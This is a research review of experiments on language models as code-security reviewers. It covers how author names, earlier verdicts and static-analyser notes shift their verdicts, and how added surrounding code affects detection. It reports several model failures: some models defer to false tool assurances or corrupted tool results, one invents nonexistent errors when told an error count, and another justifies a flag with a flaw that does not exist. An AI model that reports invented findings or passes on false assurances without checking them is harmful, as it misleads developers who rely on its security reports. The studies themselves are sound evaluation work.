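Naming an author can change a model's verdicts even when two different authors produce similar results. When the prompt named no author, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73% of the flawed functions and 63% of the patched ones. With either the senior engineer or the junior developer, it flagged 82% to 83% of the flawed functions and 78% to 80% of the patched ones. Recall differed by less than one point between the two, but naming either one raised recall by about 10 points and false alarms by about 15. The performance-record text did not raise Claude's recall above the neutral level for either contributor,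 although false alarms still rose by about 5 points. Claude's verdicts on individual functions also changed in both directions, which can't be seen in the average. Qwen reacted much more strongly to the performance record, and its recall rose from 39% to 64% with the established contributor and to 75% with the newcomer.

GPT 5.2 flagged more code when it was told that a senior engineer had written it, and its recall rose from 90% to 94%. Recall was almost unchanged when it was told that the author was a junior developer.

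Author effects do not appear in every reviewing task. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large academic manuscripts with prestigious authors, less prestigious authors or none. Neither the models' scores nor their detection of errors differed significantly. The models and the task differ from those in the code experiment, so this result does not contradict it, but it is a reason not to assume that every language model defers to a famous name.

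### An earlier verdict

Stating the result of an earlier check in the prompt had a large effect on some models that had hardly distinguished between authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 61% of the flawed functions when told that an automated analysis had marked them safe, and 89% when told it had marked them unsafe. For patched functions, the figures were 51% and 84%.

In five models that responded in the expected direction, Shahriar and colleagues found that softer wording weakened the effect of reassuring messages but not of alarming ones. Explicitly calling the code "safe" moved recall by an average of 11 points from neutral, while saying that it had passed its pre-merge checks moved recall by only 4. Alarming messages moved recall by 8 points with either wording.

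Two models reacted in the opposite direction. An explicit "vulnerable" verdict lowered the share of flawed functions that GPT 5.2 flagged by 9 points compared with the neutral prompt, while an explicit "safe" verdict hardly changed it. Mistral's gap was −9 points with the explicit verdict and +22 with the implied one, and its direction also reversed in Java and Python. Shahriar and colleagues could not explain these reversals, which are a good reason not to generalise from a single wording. Anyone who tested only the explicit version would have concluded that Mistral resists earlier verdicts.

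*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) found a similar effect with code smells, which are signs of poor design rather than security flaws. When the prompt expressed a belief about the code, models changed up to 72% of their verdicts, even though the code was the same.

A verdict without details gives the reviewer nothing to check against the code, unlike the detailed static analyser notes that Liu and Gao tested.

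### More willing to flag, but no better at telling code apart

LLaMA 3.3 with the performance-record text illustrates the main finding and had the largest recall gap in the experiment. Describing the author as a newcomer instead of a long-time contributor raised recall by 45.85 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 44.59. Across 435 pairs, the model flagged about 199 more flawed functions and 194 more patched ones.

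Psychologists have a standard way to separate the two things that could be changing here, called signal detection theory. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give its two measures:

- Discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In code review, H is recall and F is the false-positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell flawed code from patched code. A lower c means the reviewer flags code as flawed more readily. These formulas give the following results for LLaMA 3.3.

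| Author in the prompt | Flawed functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-time contributor | 39.4% | 35.3% | 52.9% | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| None | 52.2% | 49.4% | 51.4% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| First-time contributor | 85.3% | 79.9% | 51.8% | 0.21 | −0.94 |

The text about the author moved LLaMA 3.3's criterion, its threshold for calling code vulnerable, by more than one unit. It made almost no difference to discriminability, the model's ability to tell vulnerable code from other code, which stayed close to zero.

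The other models followed the same pattern, and on average each extra point of recall gap came with an extra 0.99 points of false-positive gap. Shahriar and colleagues also checked whether any text raised recall above neutral by more than it raised the false-positive rate. This happened in 14 of the 48 combinations of model and text, by at most 3.6 points. All 14 used open-weight models, although 18 of the combinations used commercial ones.

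The models' explanations support the same conclusion. GPT 5.2 passed nine flawed functions both with the neutral prompt and when the prompt named the junior developer, but flagged them when it named the senior security engineer. Shahriar and colleagues read its explanations and found that it had identified the real flaw in two cases and part of it in another two, and was wrong in the remaining five.

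One of the nine contained a multi-step flaw. The function asserts that certain names in a saved file are unique, but nothing checks the file first, so duplicate names crash the program. A reviewer has to connect the assertion with the missing check to find the flaw. GPT 5.2 instead reported a pointer that might outlive the data it points to, a problem that did not exist. A score based on verdicts alone counts that answer as a detection.

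A proofreading experiment produced a similar effect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) told six models how many errors a passage contained, sometimes incorrectly. Raising the stated number by four made the two GPT and two Claude models report between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors, while the two Gemini models' counts hardly changed. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and five that did not exist, and still missed the other three.

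### Bias, sensible caution or too little skill to measure

Shahriar and colleagues interpret their results as cognitive bias, but they consider the objection that some of the text is useful evidence, since a junior author or a failed check might justify a closer look. They reply that a closer look at patched code would find nothing wrong, so it should not cause more false alarms. They add that a distinguished author does not remove a flaw, yet models told that the author was distinguished missed flaws they had caught without that text.

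This is good evidence that the models did not look more closely, but weaker evidence that they were being irrational. A reviewer who cannot tell from the code whether it is flawed has reason to use other available information, and doing so raises both detections and false alarms. In a real project, code that fails a security check probably is more likely to contain a flaw. In the experiment, the researchers attached the same result to both versions of every function, so it could not help distinguish them, but the models had no way to detect this. It is much harder to justify LLaMA 3.3 flagging more than twice as much code because the code's author once submitted a slow patch.

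The models' poor performance with the neutral prompt is a bigger problem for the claim about ability. LLaMA 4 flagged 91% of the flawed functions and 91% of the patched ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, flagging 92% of the flawed functions and 80% of the patched ones, which is a d′ of only about 0.55. The models were already so poor at telling the two apart that a reassuring sentence could not make them much worse. The experiment therefore cannot show that these texts would leave a good reviewer's judgement intact, although it clearly shows that they did not turn poor reviewers into good ones.

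The output format may have contributed. Besides keeping explanations to ten words, the models had to give the verdict first and were told not to explain their thinking. With room to reason, they might have relied less on the surrounding text, especially for multi-step flaws, where a verdict requires several facts.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's study is a useful comparison because models are much better at the task it tested. In November 2026, they reported how 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, responded to safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). Refusing an unsafe request counted as a detection, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm. Average d′ was above 2 for every type of prompt they compared.

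Even there, the prompts mainly changed the criterion. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. Prompt type accounted for about 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained. For discriminability, the figure was 8%, and the direction of the differences varied from model to model. The three commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, and refusing a request is a different task from finding a flaw. Still, the result makes it less likely that Shahriar's pattern is only a by-product of weak reviewers.

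### Whether flaws that need reasoning are more sensitive

Shahriar and colleagues also report that flaws needing semantic reasoning are generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to this kind of text as flaws with a recognisable pattern. They sorted 14 flaw types into these two groups and compared the average size of the recall gap in each. If this is right, the surrounding text would matter most for multi-step flaws.

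| Text | Types that need reasoning | Pattern types | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 16.97 points | 8.58 points | 2.0 |
| Earlier check | 16.79 points | 10.47 points | 1.6 |
| Task, aim | 23.23 points | 18.00 points | 1.3 |
| Task, consequences | 25.72 points | 24.81 points | 1.0 |

The quoted range excludes the consequences text, which produced the largest average gap and affected both groups almost equally. Shahriar and colleagues attribute this to the reassuring sentence, which was strong enough to make models pass even obvious flaws.

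The researchers defined the categories themselves, and one choice is questionable. They classed race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations runs first, as a pattern type. This was the only type on which the two researchers who did the sorting initially disagreed. Finding a race usually means working out what another part of the program could do between two lines that each look correct, so it requires reasoning by most definitions.

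Moving race conditions to the other group does not overturn the result. The averages for author text become 15.8 and 9.0 points, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.0. The ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.5 for an earlier check and rises from 1.3 to 1.5 for the task's aim.

Part of the difference probably arises because the models had less room to improve on pattern flaws. With the neutral prompt, four models already averaged 91% recall on pattern flaws, compared with 79% on flaws that need reasoning. Asking for violations raised recall by 4 points on the first group and 11 points on the second. If the averages and the gains cover the same models, asking for violations helped them find about half of the flaws they had missed in each group, 46% for pattern flaws and 54% for the others.

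Limited room for recall to change cannot explain everything, though. Attributing the code to a senior security engineer mostly lowered recall in the open-weight models, and recall for pattern flaws had further to fall. Shahriar and colleagues favour the explanation that a model is less certain about code that looks mostly correct, so a small change in what it is told is enough to change its verdict. That fits the results on authorship, but they did not measure certainty directly.

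The comparison by type also covers only flawed functions. Verdicts on the patched versions may have changed just as much, as they did in the data as a whole. So a large recall gap on use-after-free flaws, for instance, shows that the models' verdicts on that code are easy to change, not that alarming text helps the models trace an object from where the program frees it to its next use.

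## Experiments that give the reviewer a static analyser's notes

A static analyser's output is more detailed than a bare verdict, because each entry identifies a line and a specific problem that a reviewer can look up in the code. Many review systems now pass that output to a language model. For example, GitHub (2025) announced that its Copilot code review would combine the model's findings with those of CodeQL and ESLint, two widely used analysers.

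Researchers usually give the reviewer an analyser's notes because analysers raise more false alarms than people can comfortably sort. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 alarms that Tencent's analyser had raised on the company's advertising software. Reviewers had judged 328 of them false, and developers typically spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. The best combination of model and program analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept recall high. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) reports that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 cut the false-positive rate on a standard test set from 98.3% to 6.3%.

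Those figures measure whole pipelines, so they don't show how a model responds to an incorrect note. Analysers flag sound code and sometimes report checks that don't exist.

People who work with automated aids are known to be prone to automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition that covers both omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. Experience only partly protects against automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a mammogram study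 in which a wrong suggestion cut very experienced radiologists' correct ratings from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced radiologists' from 80% to 20%.

### How Liu and Gao varied the notes

In October 2026, Liu and Gao tested whether language models have the same weakness when they review code. The question came from their preliminary study. When deepseek-chat predicted the output of short Python programs step by step, all 337 of its checkable statements about program structure were correct. In its audit of 30 pairs, adding an analyser's facts raised its score only from 10 correct pairs to 11. Presenting the facts as a checklist reduced the score to 5 or 6, because the model called more functions safe after working through the list. In several cases it abandoned its correct judgement in favour of a note. Since the model could evidently read the code, Liu and Gao turned to how it weighs a tool's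 output.

They wrote a simple analyser for C and C++ that examines one function at a time. For each risky operation, such as an array access or a division, it lists the conditions that hold on every path to that point and anything the function fails to guarantee. They ran it on pairs from PrimeVul and gave models the same function with six different sets of notes.

| Notes | Content | Functions |
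|---|---|---|
| None | The function only | 374 |
| All true | Everything the analyser reports | 374 |
| True and relevant | Only notes on operations that the fix touches | 189 |
| True and irrelevant | Only warnings about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance | Flawed versions only: the relevant warnings replaced by invented guarantees | 83 |
| False warning | Patched versions only: a note that the check added by the fix is missing or does not protect the operation | 97 |

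In one pair, the flawed version uses a number called pps_id as an array position without checking that it isn't negative. The true note warns about this. The false assurance is that the function checks the number on line 12, but line 12 contains only a return statement, so anyone who reads that line can see that the note is wrong.

The main comparison is between false and true notes about the same operations. Any note about the right operation is a hint, because it draws attention to the place where the flaw is or was. If Liu and Gao had compared false notes with no notes, they would have mixed the effect of the hint with the effect of the falsehood. They kept the operation and the placement constant, so the difference comes from what the notes claim.

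On a flawed function, however, the false assurance replaces the correct warning in the true notes, so a fall in detection combines the loss of good advice with the effect of bad advice.

The whole study covers 16,572 audits, with eleven model configurations and 916 pairs in four separate sets. The main results come from 187 pairs of functions with at most 150 lines. All the models are from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Only two configurations ran with built-in reasoning switched on, at low effort, though the prompt for every model included an instruction to reason step by step before its verdict.

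### What true and false notes did

True notes from the analyser hardly improved accuracy. Showing deepseek-chat everything the analyser reported raised its accuracy by 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to +0.07, and the effect on deepseek-flash was the same size. Restricting the notes to the relevant operations raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 0.06, which was not significant either. True notes about other operations had no effect.

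False notes had a larger effect, but they did harm in only one direction. The table shows the first four configurations, with true relevant notes to the left of each arrow and false notes to the right.

| Model | Flawed functions detected, true notes → false assurance | Patched functions cleared, true notes → false warning |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
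| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning (60 pairs) | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flawed functions that it had caught with true notes and caught one that it had missed. Its detection rate fell by 11 points. True, relevant notes had raised the rate by about 6 points over no notes on an overlapping set of functions, so perhaps half of the fall comes from losing a correct warning.

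All four configurations correctly cleared more patched functions when given a note with a false warning that a check was missing, and the increase was significant for the first two. The warning led the model to examine the operation, where it found the check.

Among seven more models, false assurances cut detection by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. All of these drops were statistically significant. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

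The size of the harm varied from set to set. For deepseek-chat it was 11 points on the main set, 9 on a second and 6 on a third, and the last two were not significant. False assurances had no effect on qwen-plus in the main set but lowered its score by 11 points on new pairs. When Liu and Gao pooled the sets afterwards, both models lost 8 points, which is probably the fairest estimate for these two.

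### A measure that takes direction into account

Accuracy is a poor measure of how far a model defers to a note. A model that already flags nearly every function has little room to flag more when it reads a false warning, so it appears to resist the warning whether or not it checked it. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on flawed functions
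- Warning shift = P(vulnerable | false warning) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on patched functions
- Asymmetry = assurance shift − warning shift

A shift of zero means the false note had the same effect as true notes about the same operations, and a negative shift means it backfired. For deepseek-chat, a net seven of 83 flawed functions moved to a "safe" verdict, a shift of about +0.08. Of the ten flawed functions it no longer flagged, two ended with no verdict. Eight of 67 patched functions moved away from a "vulnerable" verdict, a shift of −0.12. The asymmetry is therefore about +0.20.

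Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing the first four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and fixed the analysis before running the seven new models. No outside party time-stamped the plan. The asymmetry was positive in six of the seven new models, and the mean across all seven was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24). The exception, kimi-k2.6, flagged 79% of functions when given true notes, and neither kind of false note changed that rate.

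The measure only partly removes the problem of limited room. With true notes, most of these models flagged far more than half of the flawed functions, so assurances had more room to move verdicts than warnings did. Limited room can shrink the warning shift towards zero but can't make it negative, and in the new models the shift averaged −0.06.

### Whether the models checked the notes

The written answers help explain the asymmetry. By a conservative keyword count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false warnings but only 28% of false assurances. It typically responded to a false warning by examining the flagged operation, quoting the check and calling the note a false positive. It more often repeated a false assurance as fact and moved on to other operations. Six of the seven new models also disputed false warnings more often than false assurances. The first qwen-plus model disputed false assurances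 more often, and they did not mislead it on the same functions.

Some of the asymmetry probably arises because false assurances are harder to refute than false warnings, since finding a check in the code is easier than establishing that there is none. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat only to verify each claim. It refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false warnings, so it could usually refute an assurance when told to look. The gap was wider for whole functions. Among 57 pairs, it refuted every false assurance for 36 of the flawed versions and every false warning for 48 of the patched ones.

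In the same test, deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true guarantees. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, also found that models rejected correct warnings in a larger test. They gave models 200 analyser warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. Three set-ups that left the decision to GPT-5.5 dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40. Liu and Gao advise developers to worry most about an analyser's guarantees, but these results give developers reason to worry about dismissed warnings too.

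Models can also follow warnings too readily when they write code. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, passed analyser alerts to three models while the models wrote programs. One alert flagged a network setting that the task required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which broke the program, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Unlike Liu and Gao's false warnings, this alert described a setting that was in the code, so rereading the code could not refute it.

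### Attempts to reduce misplaced trust

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how much deepseek-chat's detection of flawed functions changed when the notes contained false assurances.

| Change to the presentation | Functions used | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Main set | +11 points |
| Remove all assurances and keep the warnings | Main set | No effect |
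| Print the cited line next to the note | Main set | No effect |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | Main set | +18 |
| The same rewording | New pairs | +8, not significant |
| Check each note in a separate call and drop refuted notes | Development set | +6 |
| Check each note in a separate call and list refuted notes as contradicted | Development set | +13 |
| Have the model audit without notes first, then reconsider | Development set | +5 |
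| Combine the last two | Development set | +6 |

Rewording the assurances was a simple change that at first produced a gain with an adjusted p-value of 0.001, but the gain shrank by more than half on 192 pairs that had not been used to choose the wording. Liu and Gao had picked the best of four prompts on the same 83 functions they used to score it, which tends to exaggerate its effect. Printing the cited line failed even though that line contradicted the false note.

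They then chose a method on one set of pairs and tested it once on 300 others. In this method, a separate call compares each note with the code and quotes the deciding line. The reviewer then receives a list of the notes that the code contradicts, along with the remaining notes, with any unconfirmed ones marked. This raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). For qwen-plus, detection rose by 6 points under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was significant.

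True, relevant notes did not change deepseek-chat's overall accuracy. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because accuracy is averaged over flawed and patched functions, so a rise in detections could cancel out a rise in false alarms.

Instructions have done somewhat better elsewhere. When Li and colleagues told a GPT-5.5 agent to give priority to not missing bugs, it dismissed 11 of the 40 confirmed bugs instead of 18, and correctly dismissed 123 false alarms instead of 124. Instructions rarely raise detection with so few extra false alarms, though 11 is still a lot of bugs to miss. Li and colleagues' own system has the model write a small program that recreates the surrounding code, and a conventional analyser then decides whether the error can occur. With GPT-5.5, this system removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the confirmed bugs.

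In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction outside code review. They corrupted the results of web searches, delegated summaries and calculations, and told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. The instruction lowered the share of false results the models adopted from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for calculations.

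### Willingness to flag, or something more

Shahriar and colleagues concluded that text about authors, tasks and earlier verdicts changes only how willing a model is to flag code. Liu and Gao argue that their own result is different. If a note changed only that willingness, they reason, false assurances and false warnings would move verdicts towards their claims by similar amounts, and the asymmetry would be zero.

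The argument has a gap, because a model that cleared code more readily whenever it was given a false note of any kind would also produce a positive asymmetry, without getting better at distinguishing flawed code from patched code. On average, both kinds of false note did move verdicts towards safe. Shahriar and colleagues saw a hint of such a reaction in GPT 5.2, which detected fewer real flaws when told that an analysis had marked the code vulnerable. Liu and Gao put false assurances only on flawed functions and false warnings only on patched ones. To test this explanation, researchers would need to put each kind of false note on both versions of a function and compare recall with the false-positive rate.

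The models' answers are better evidence for their view. A general reluctance to flag flaws would not lead a model to find and quote the specific check that a note described as missing. Both accounts are probably right, but about different inputs. A model can check a claim about line 12 against the code, but it can't do the same with a remark about a junior developer. Liu and Gao also let the models reason before deciding, while Shahriar and colleagues did not, so some of the contrast may arise because Liu and Gao's models had room to check.

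### What this means for multi-step flaws

A reviewer finds a multi-step flaw only if it examines every step, and a false assurance gives it a reason to skip one. A programmer's comment in the OpenBSD code gave a similar assurance, that the pointer was not null. If errors now lie mostly in omission and judgement, as the preliminary study found, a tool that discourages a reviewer from looking could make it especially likely to miss multi-step flaws.

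Li and colleagues give an example of a check that convincingly but wrongly appears to make code safe. A function in an Android audio driver rejects any count above 16, then uses the count in a loop that fills a 16-element array. The check is right beside the loop, but the count is defined elsewhere as a 64-bit number, and the function copies it into a 32-bit one. Some negative numbers pass the check and become positive numbers above 16 when copied. Both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed the warning about this loop.

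Liu and Gao did not test assurances like that one. A reviewer could refute theirs from the function itself, and real errors that depend on code elsewhere may be harder to catch. They also did not sort flaws by the number of facts a reviewer must combine, so their data cannot show whether detection drops more for multi-step flaws.

Their analyser ignored callers and called functions, so the small benefit of true notes applies to facts the model could already see. It is weak evidence about facts from other files, such as the call graphs that some agents receive, and it doesn't show how an agent would treat notes it had requested itself. In Yang and colleagues' calculation task, six models adopted 40% of corrupted results returned by their own tool calls, but only 2% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt.

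## Experiments that change how much surrounding code the reviewer sees

The analyser notes that Liu and Gao tested only the effect of repeating facts that the model could already find in the function. A reviewer needs more help when a fact is in another function. For example, libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories, once had a function that parsed a line of data from a server. If the line was empty, the function reported success but returned a null pointer. A function in another file called it and used the pointer without checking it. Each function looked acceptable alone, but together they could crash the program.

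When one function calls another, the first is the caller and the second is the callee. A call graph records which functions call which, so a tool can use it to collect the callers and callees of any function.

In this literature, "context" can mean the context window (the most text a model can process at once), the code that a researcher puts in that window, or the code that an agent can look up as it works. These three vary independently. A model with room for a whole project may receive a single function, and an agent with a small window can still read many files in turn.

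### The limit of the window

The size of the context window mattered a great deal for older models. *From Large to Mammoth* (Lin and Mohaisen, 2025) tested open models such as LLaMA-2 and Gemma on 140 vulnerable Java files, first with a window of 2,048 tokens and then with the largest window each model allowed. Gemma 7B correctly identified 38% of the files as vulnerable with the small window and 78% with the large one.

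Much of that gain came from Gemma giving a clear verdict more often, on 94% of the files with the large window compared with 54% with the small one. The share of clear verdicts that were correct rose only from 71% to 83%. With the small window, every open model gave a clear verdict on between 41% and 54% of the files, which suggests that they all failed on the same long files. Model size had no consistent effect. With their full windows, the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2 caught 69%, 46% and 70% of the files, respectively.

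A small context window can also distort a study without anyone noticing. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 15 papers on vulnerability detection and found that eight used at least one model with a window of 512 tokens or less, which cuts off many vulnerable functions. The input format also affects whether code fits. In *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (2026), many of the longer programs exceeded 4,096 tokens once the researchers converted them into syntax trees, which spell out the code's grammatical structure. Leading models now have room for many files, so which code they are shown usually matters more than the size of the window.

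### How often a flaw depends on other code

*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often the functions changed by a fix contain everything a reviewer needs. It used GPT-5.3-codex and a program-analysis tool to trace the statements that explain how each of 1,000 known flaws arises. In 59.7% of cases, the explanation drew on code outside the changed functions, such as another function or the definition of a type or macro. The OpenBSD flaw also depends on such code, because the subtraction is inside the macros that compare sequence numbers.

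By this method, 70.3% of the flaws involved more than one function. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of 24.3%. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since ChainVul also includes functions whose statements only help to link the essential ones.

One of its examples shows both the benefit and the drawback of adding code. A function asks a helper to allocate memory for a list of messages, then reads the list. The helper returns a null pointer when the requested length is zero, which a reviewer can learn only by reading the helper. Without reading it, a reviewer might assume that it never returns one, because it ends the program if the allocation fails. The flaw involves only these two functions, but the first has 67 direct callers and callees. Adding all 67 gives the reviewer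 the helper along with a large amount of irrelevant code.

### Adding callers and callees to the prompt

In April 2026, Lira and colleagues tested whether surrounding code helps models find flaws in practice. They used 509 known flaws in C, C++ and Python from ReposVul, a public collection. They gave four inexpensive models the flawed function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. The models had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict.

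Not every function had callers and callees in the data, so the number of samples varied between conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested on 451 functions alone, 237 with callees and 221 with callers. To compare two conditions fairly, Lira and colleagues used only the functions available in both and applied McNemar's test, which tests whether verdicts changed in one direction more often than chance would explain. The table gives recall in per cent on those shared functions, with the number of functions in brackets. An asterisk marks a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

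| Model | Alone → with callees | Alone → with callers | With callees → with callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2 → 97.9 (237) | 96.8 → 97.7 (221) | 96.9 → 97.7 (129) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 → 95.5 (157) | 99.3 → 96.4 (140) | 95.6 → 92.6 (68) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8 → 54.0* (237) | 70.6 → 69.2 (221) | 46.5 → 68.2* (129) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6 → 84.2 (222) | 87.8 → 77.0* (213) | 83.6 → 77.9 (122) |

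Two of the three significant results favour less context. Lira and colleagues say that all three do, but the third compares callees with callers, and those prompts were almost equally long, averaging 4,785 and 4,586 tokens in C. The twelve comparisons pool all three languages, but most of the functions are in C. No difference was significant in Python alone, and there were too few C++ functions to test.

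Prompt length alone cannot explain the pattern. Adding callees cut GPT-4.1 Mini's recall by 20 points, while adding callers, which made the prompt about as long, hardly changed it. For GPT-5 Mini, adding callers did more harm than adding callees. Lira and colleagues suggest that the GPT models give too much weight to irrelevant code, but they did not test this.

A more basic limitation is that every function in the study was flawed. Its reported accuracy is therefore recall, and it has no false-positive rate. The GPT models may have become worse at spotting flaws when they saw more code, or they may have flagged less code overall, whether flawed or not, as models did in the experiments on wording. Haiku could likewise have scored 98% by flagging nearly all code. Lira and colleagues also did not select flaws that depend on other functions. They checked that each function had callers or callees,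 but many functions with entirely local flaws have them too.

The added code roughly doubled the average length of the C prompts, which had been 2,367 tokens. At Haiku's price of $1 per million input tokens, this raised the cost per function from about a quarter of a cent to half a cent. The whole experiment cost between $0.87 with GPT-4.1 Mini and $7.23 with Haiku. Cost is a weak reason for a team that reviews single functions to leave out code that might help.

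### Choosing which code to add

If irrelevant code is the problem, careful selection should help. Sun and colleagues gave four model configurations, including GPT-5.5, only the code that their traced explanations drew on, a median of 2,200 tokens. This selected code contained more of the key statements than whole files or automatically collected callers and callees, even though those contexts were 3 to 100 times as long as the changed functions alone. It raised F1 by up to 13% and the share of pairs judged correctly by up to 16%.

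These gains show how much nearly ideal selection could help, but no reviewer could select code this way in practice. Sun and colleagues chose the code using the CVE entry, the discussions linked from it and the fix itself. The selection also gives the reviewer a hint, because nearly all the code shown is involved in the flaw.

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPRVul, a method that selects surrounding code without needing the answer at review time. It downloads the project and collects the callers, callees and global variables of the function under review. GPT-4.1 then writes a short security profile of each item, noting, for example, whether a caller passes on unchecked user input, and ranks the items by relevance. The reviewer receives the function along with the highest-ranked items that fit.

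The reviewer is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained to write structured explanations of why a function is flawed or safe. GPT-4.1 wrote the training examples using each function's fix, CVE description and other details. During testing, Qwen received only the function and the selected context.

The table compares this system with UniXcoder, a small model that classifies code without writing an explanation. The scores are percentage accuracy on three balanced sets, where guessing would get 50%.

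| Model and input | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, function alone | 56.7 | 63.7 | 58.2 |
| UniXcoder, raw context added | 54.2 | 62.9 | 55.2 |
| UniXcoder, selected context added | 55.3 | 62.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 32B, selection but no reasoning | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning but no selection | 65.4 | 72.2 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 32B, both | 67.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 |

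Raw context lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 points in all six of the study's tests, three with UniXcoder and three with CodeBERT, another small model. But these models had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the functions themselves could be that long, which often left little or no room for surrounding code. The result therefore mixes the effect of extra code with that of a small window, and it is poor evidence about a large chat model. On PrimeVul, raw context raised CodeBERT's recall from 63% to 73% while slightly lowering its accuracy, so the context mostly made it flag more functions as vulnerable.

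The Qwen results suggest that training on explanations mattered far more than selection. Removing it lowered accuracy by 12.5 to 21.4 points, to barely above chance, while removing selection lowered it by only 1.6 to 2.4 points. The figures still support Li, Zhang and colleagues' description of the two parts as complementary. The full system also uses a much larger model than UniXcoder, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the value of context.

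Results by flaw type fit the idea that seeing other functions matters most when one of them may contain a check. On PrimeVul, the full system beat UniXcoder by 27 points on flaws in permissions and access control, though this category had only 48 functions. It scored 7 points below UniXcoder on double frees in TitanVul, a category with 29 functions. To find a double free, a reviewer has to follow the order of events along different paths, and more code can add more paths.

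### Letting the reviewer look code up

An agent can avoid the selection problem by opening a function only when it has a reason to. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with fixed context. Its test set, JitVul, has 879 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul, each linked to the matching version of its project.

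GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each ran in three set-ups. In the first, the model saw only the function. In the second, it also saw up to five callers and five callees, chosen because their text resembled the function's. In the third, it ran as an agent that could list callers and callees and open a function's code, and it wrote down a thought before each step. The table gives F1, with the share of pairs judged correctly in brackets.

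| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.66 (1.0%) | 0.56 (3.4%) |
| Plain model, step by step | 0.62 (15.0%) | 0.65 (3.4%) |
| Fixed callers and callees | 0.63 (1.0%) | 0.53 (2.1%) |
| Fixed callers and callees, step by step | 0.63 (18.7%) | 0.66 (4.9%) |
| Agent | 0.58 (17.6%) | 0.57 (12.6%) |
| Agent, step by step | 0.58 (19.1%) | 0.57 (16.8%) |

With a basic prompt, GPT-4o had its highest F1 without tools but judged only about nine of the 879 pairs correctly. As an agent, it had a lower F1 but judged about 155 pairs correctly. Flagging more functions can raise F1 even when the model judges fewer pairs correctly. A reviewer that flagged every function would have an F1 of 0.67 but get no pairs right. Yildiz and colleagues report that the models without tools called more than 90% of functions vulnerable in some settings.

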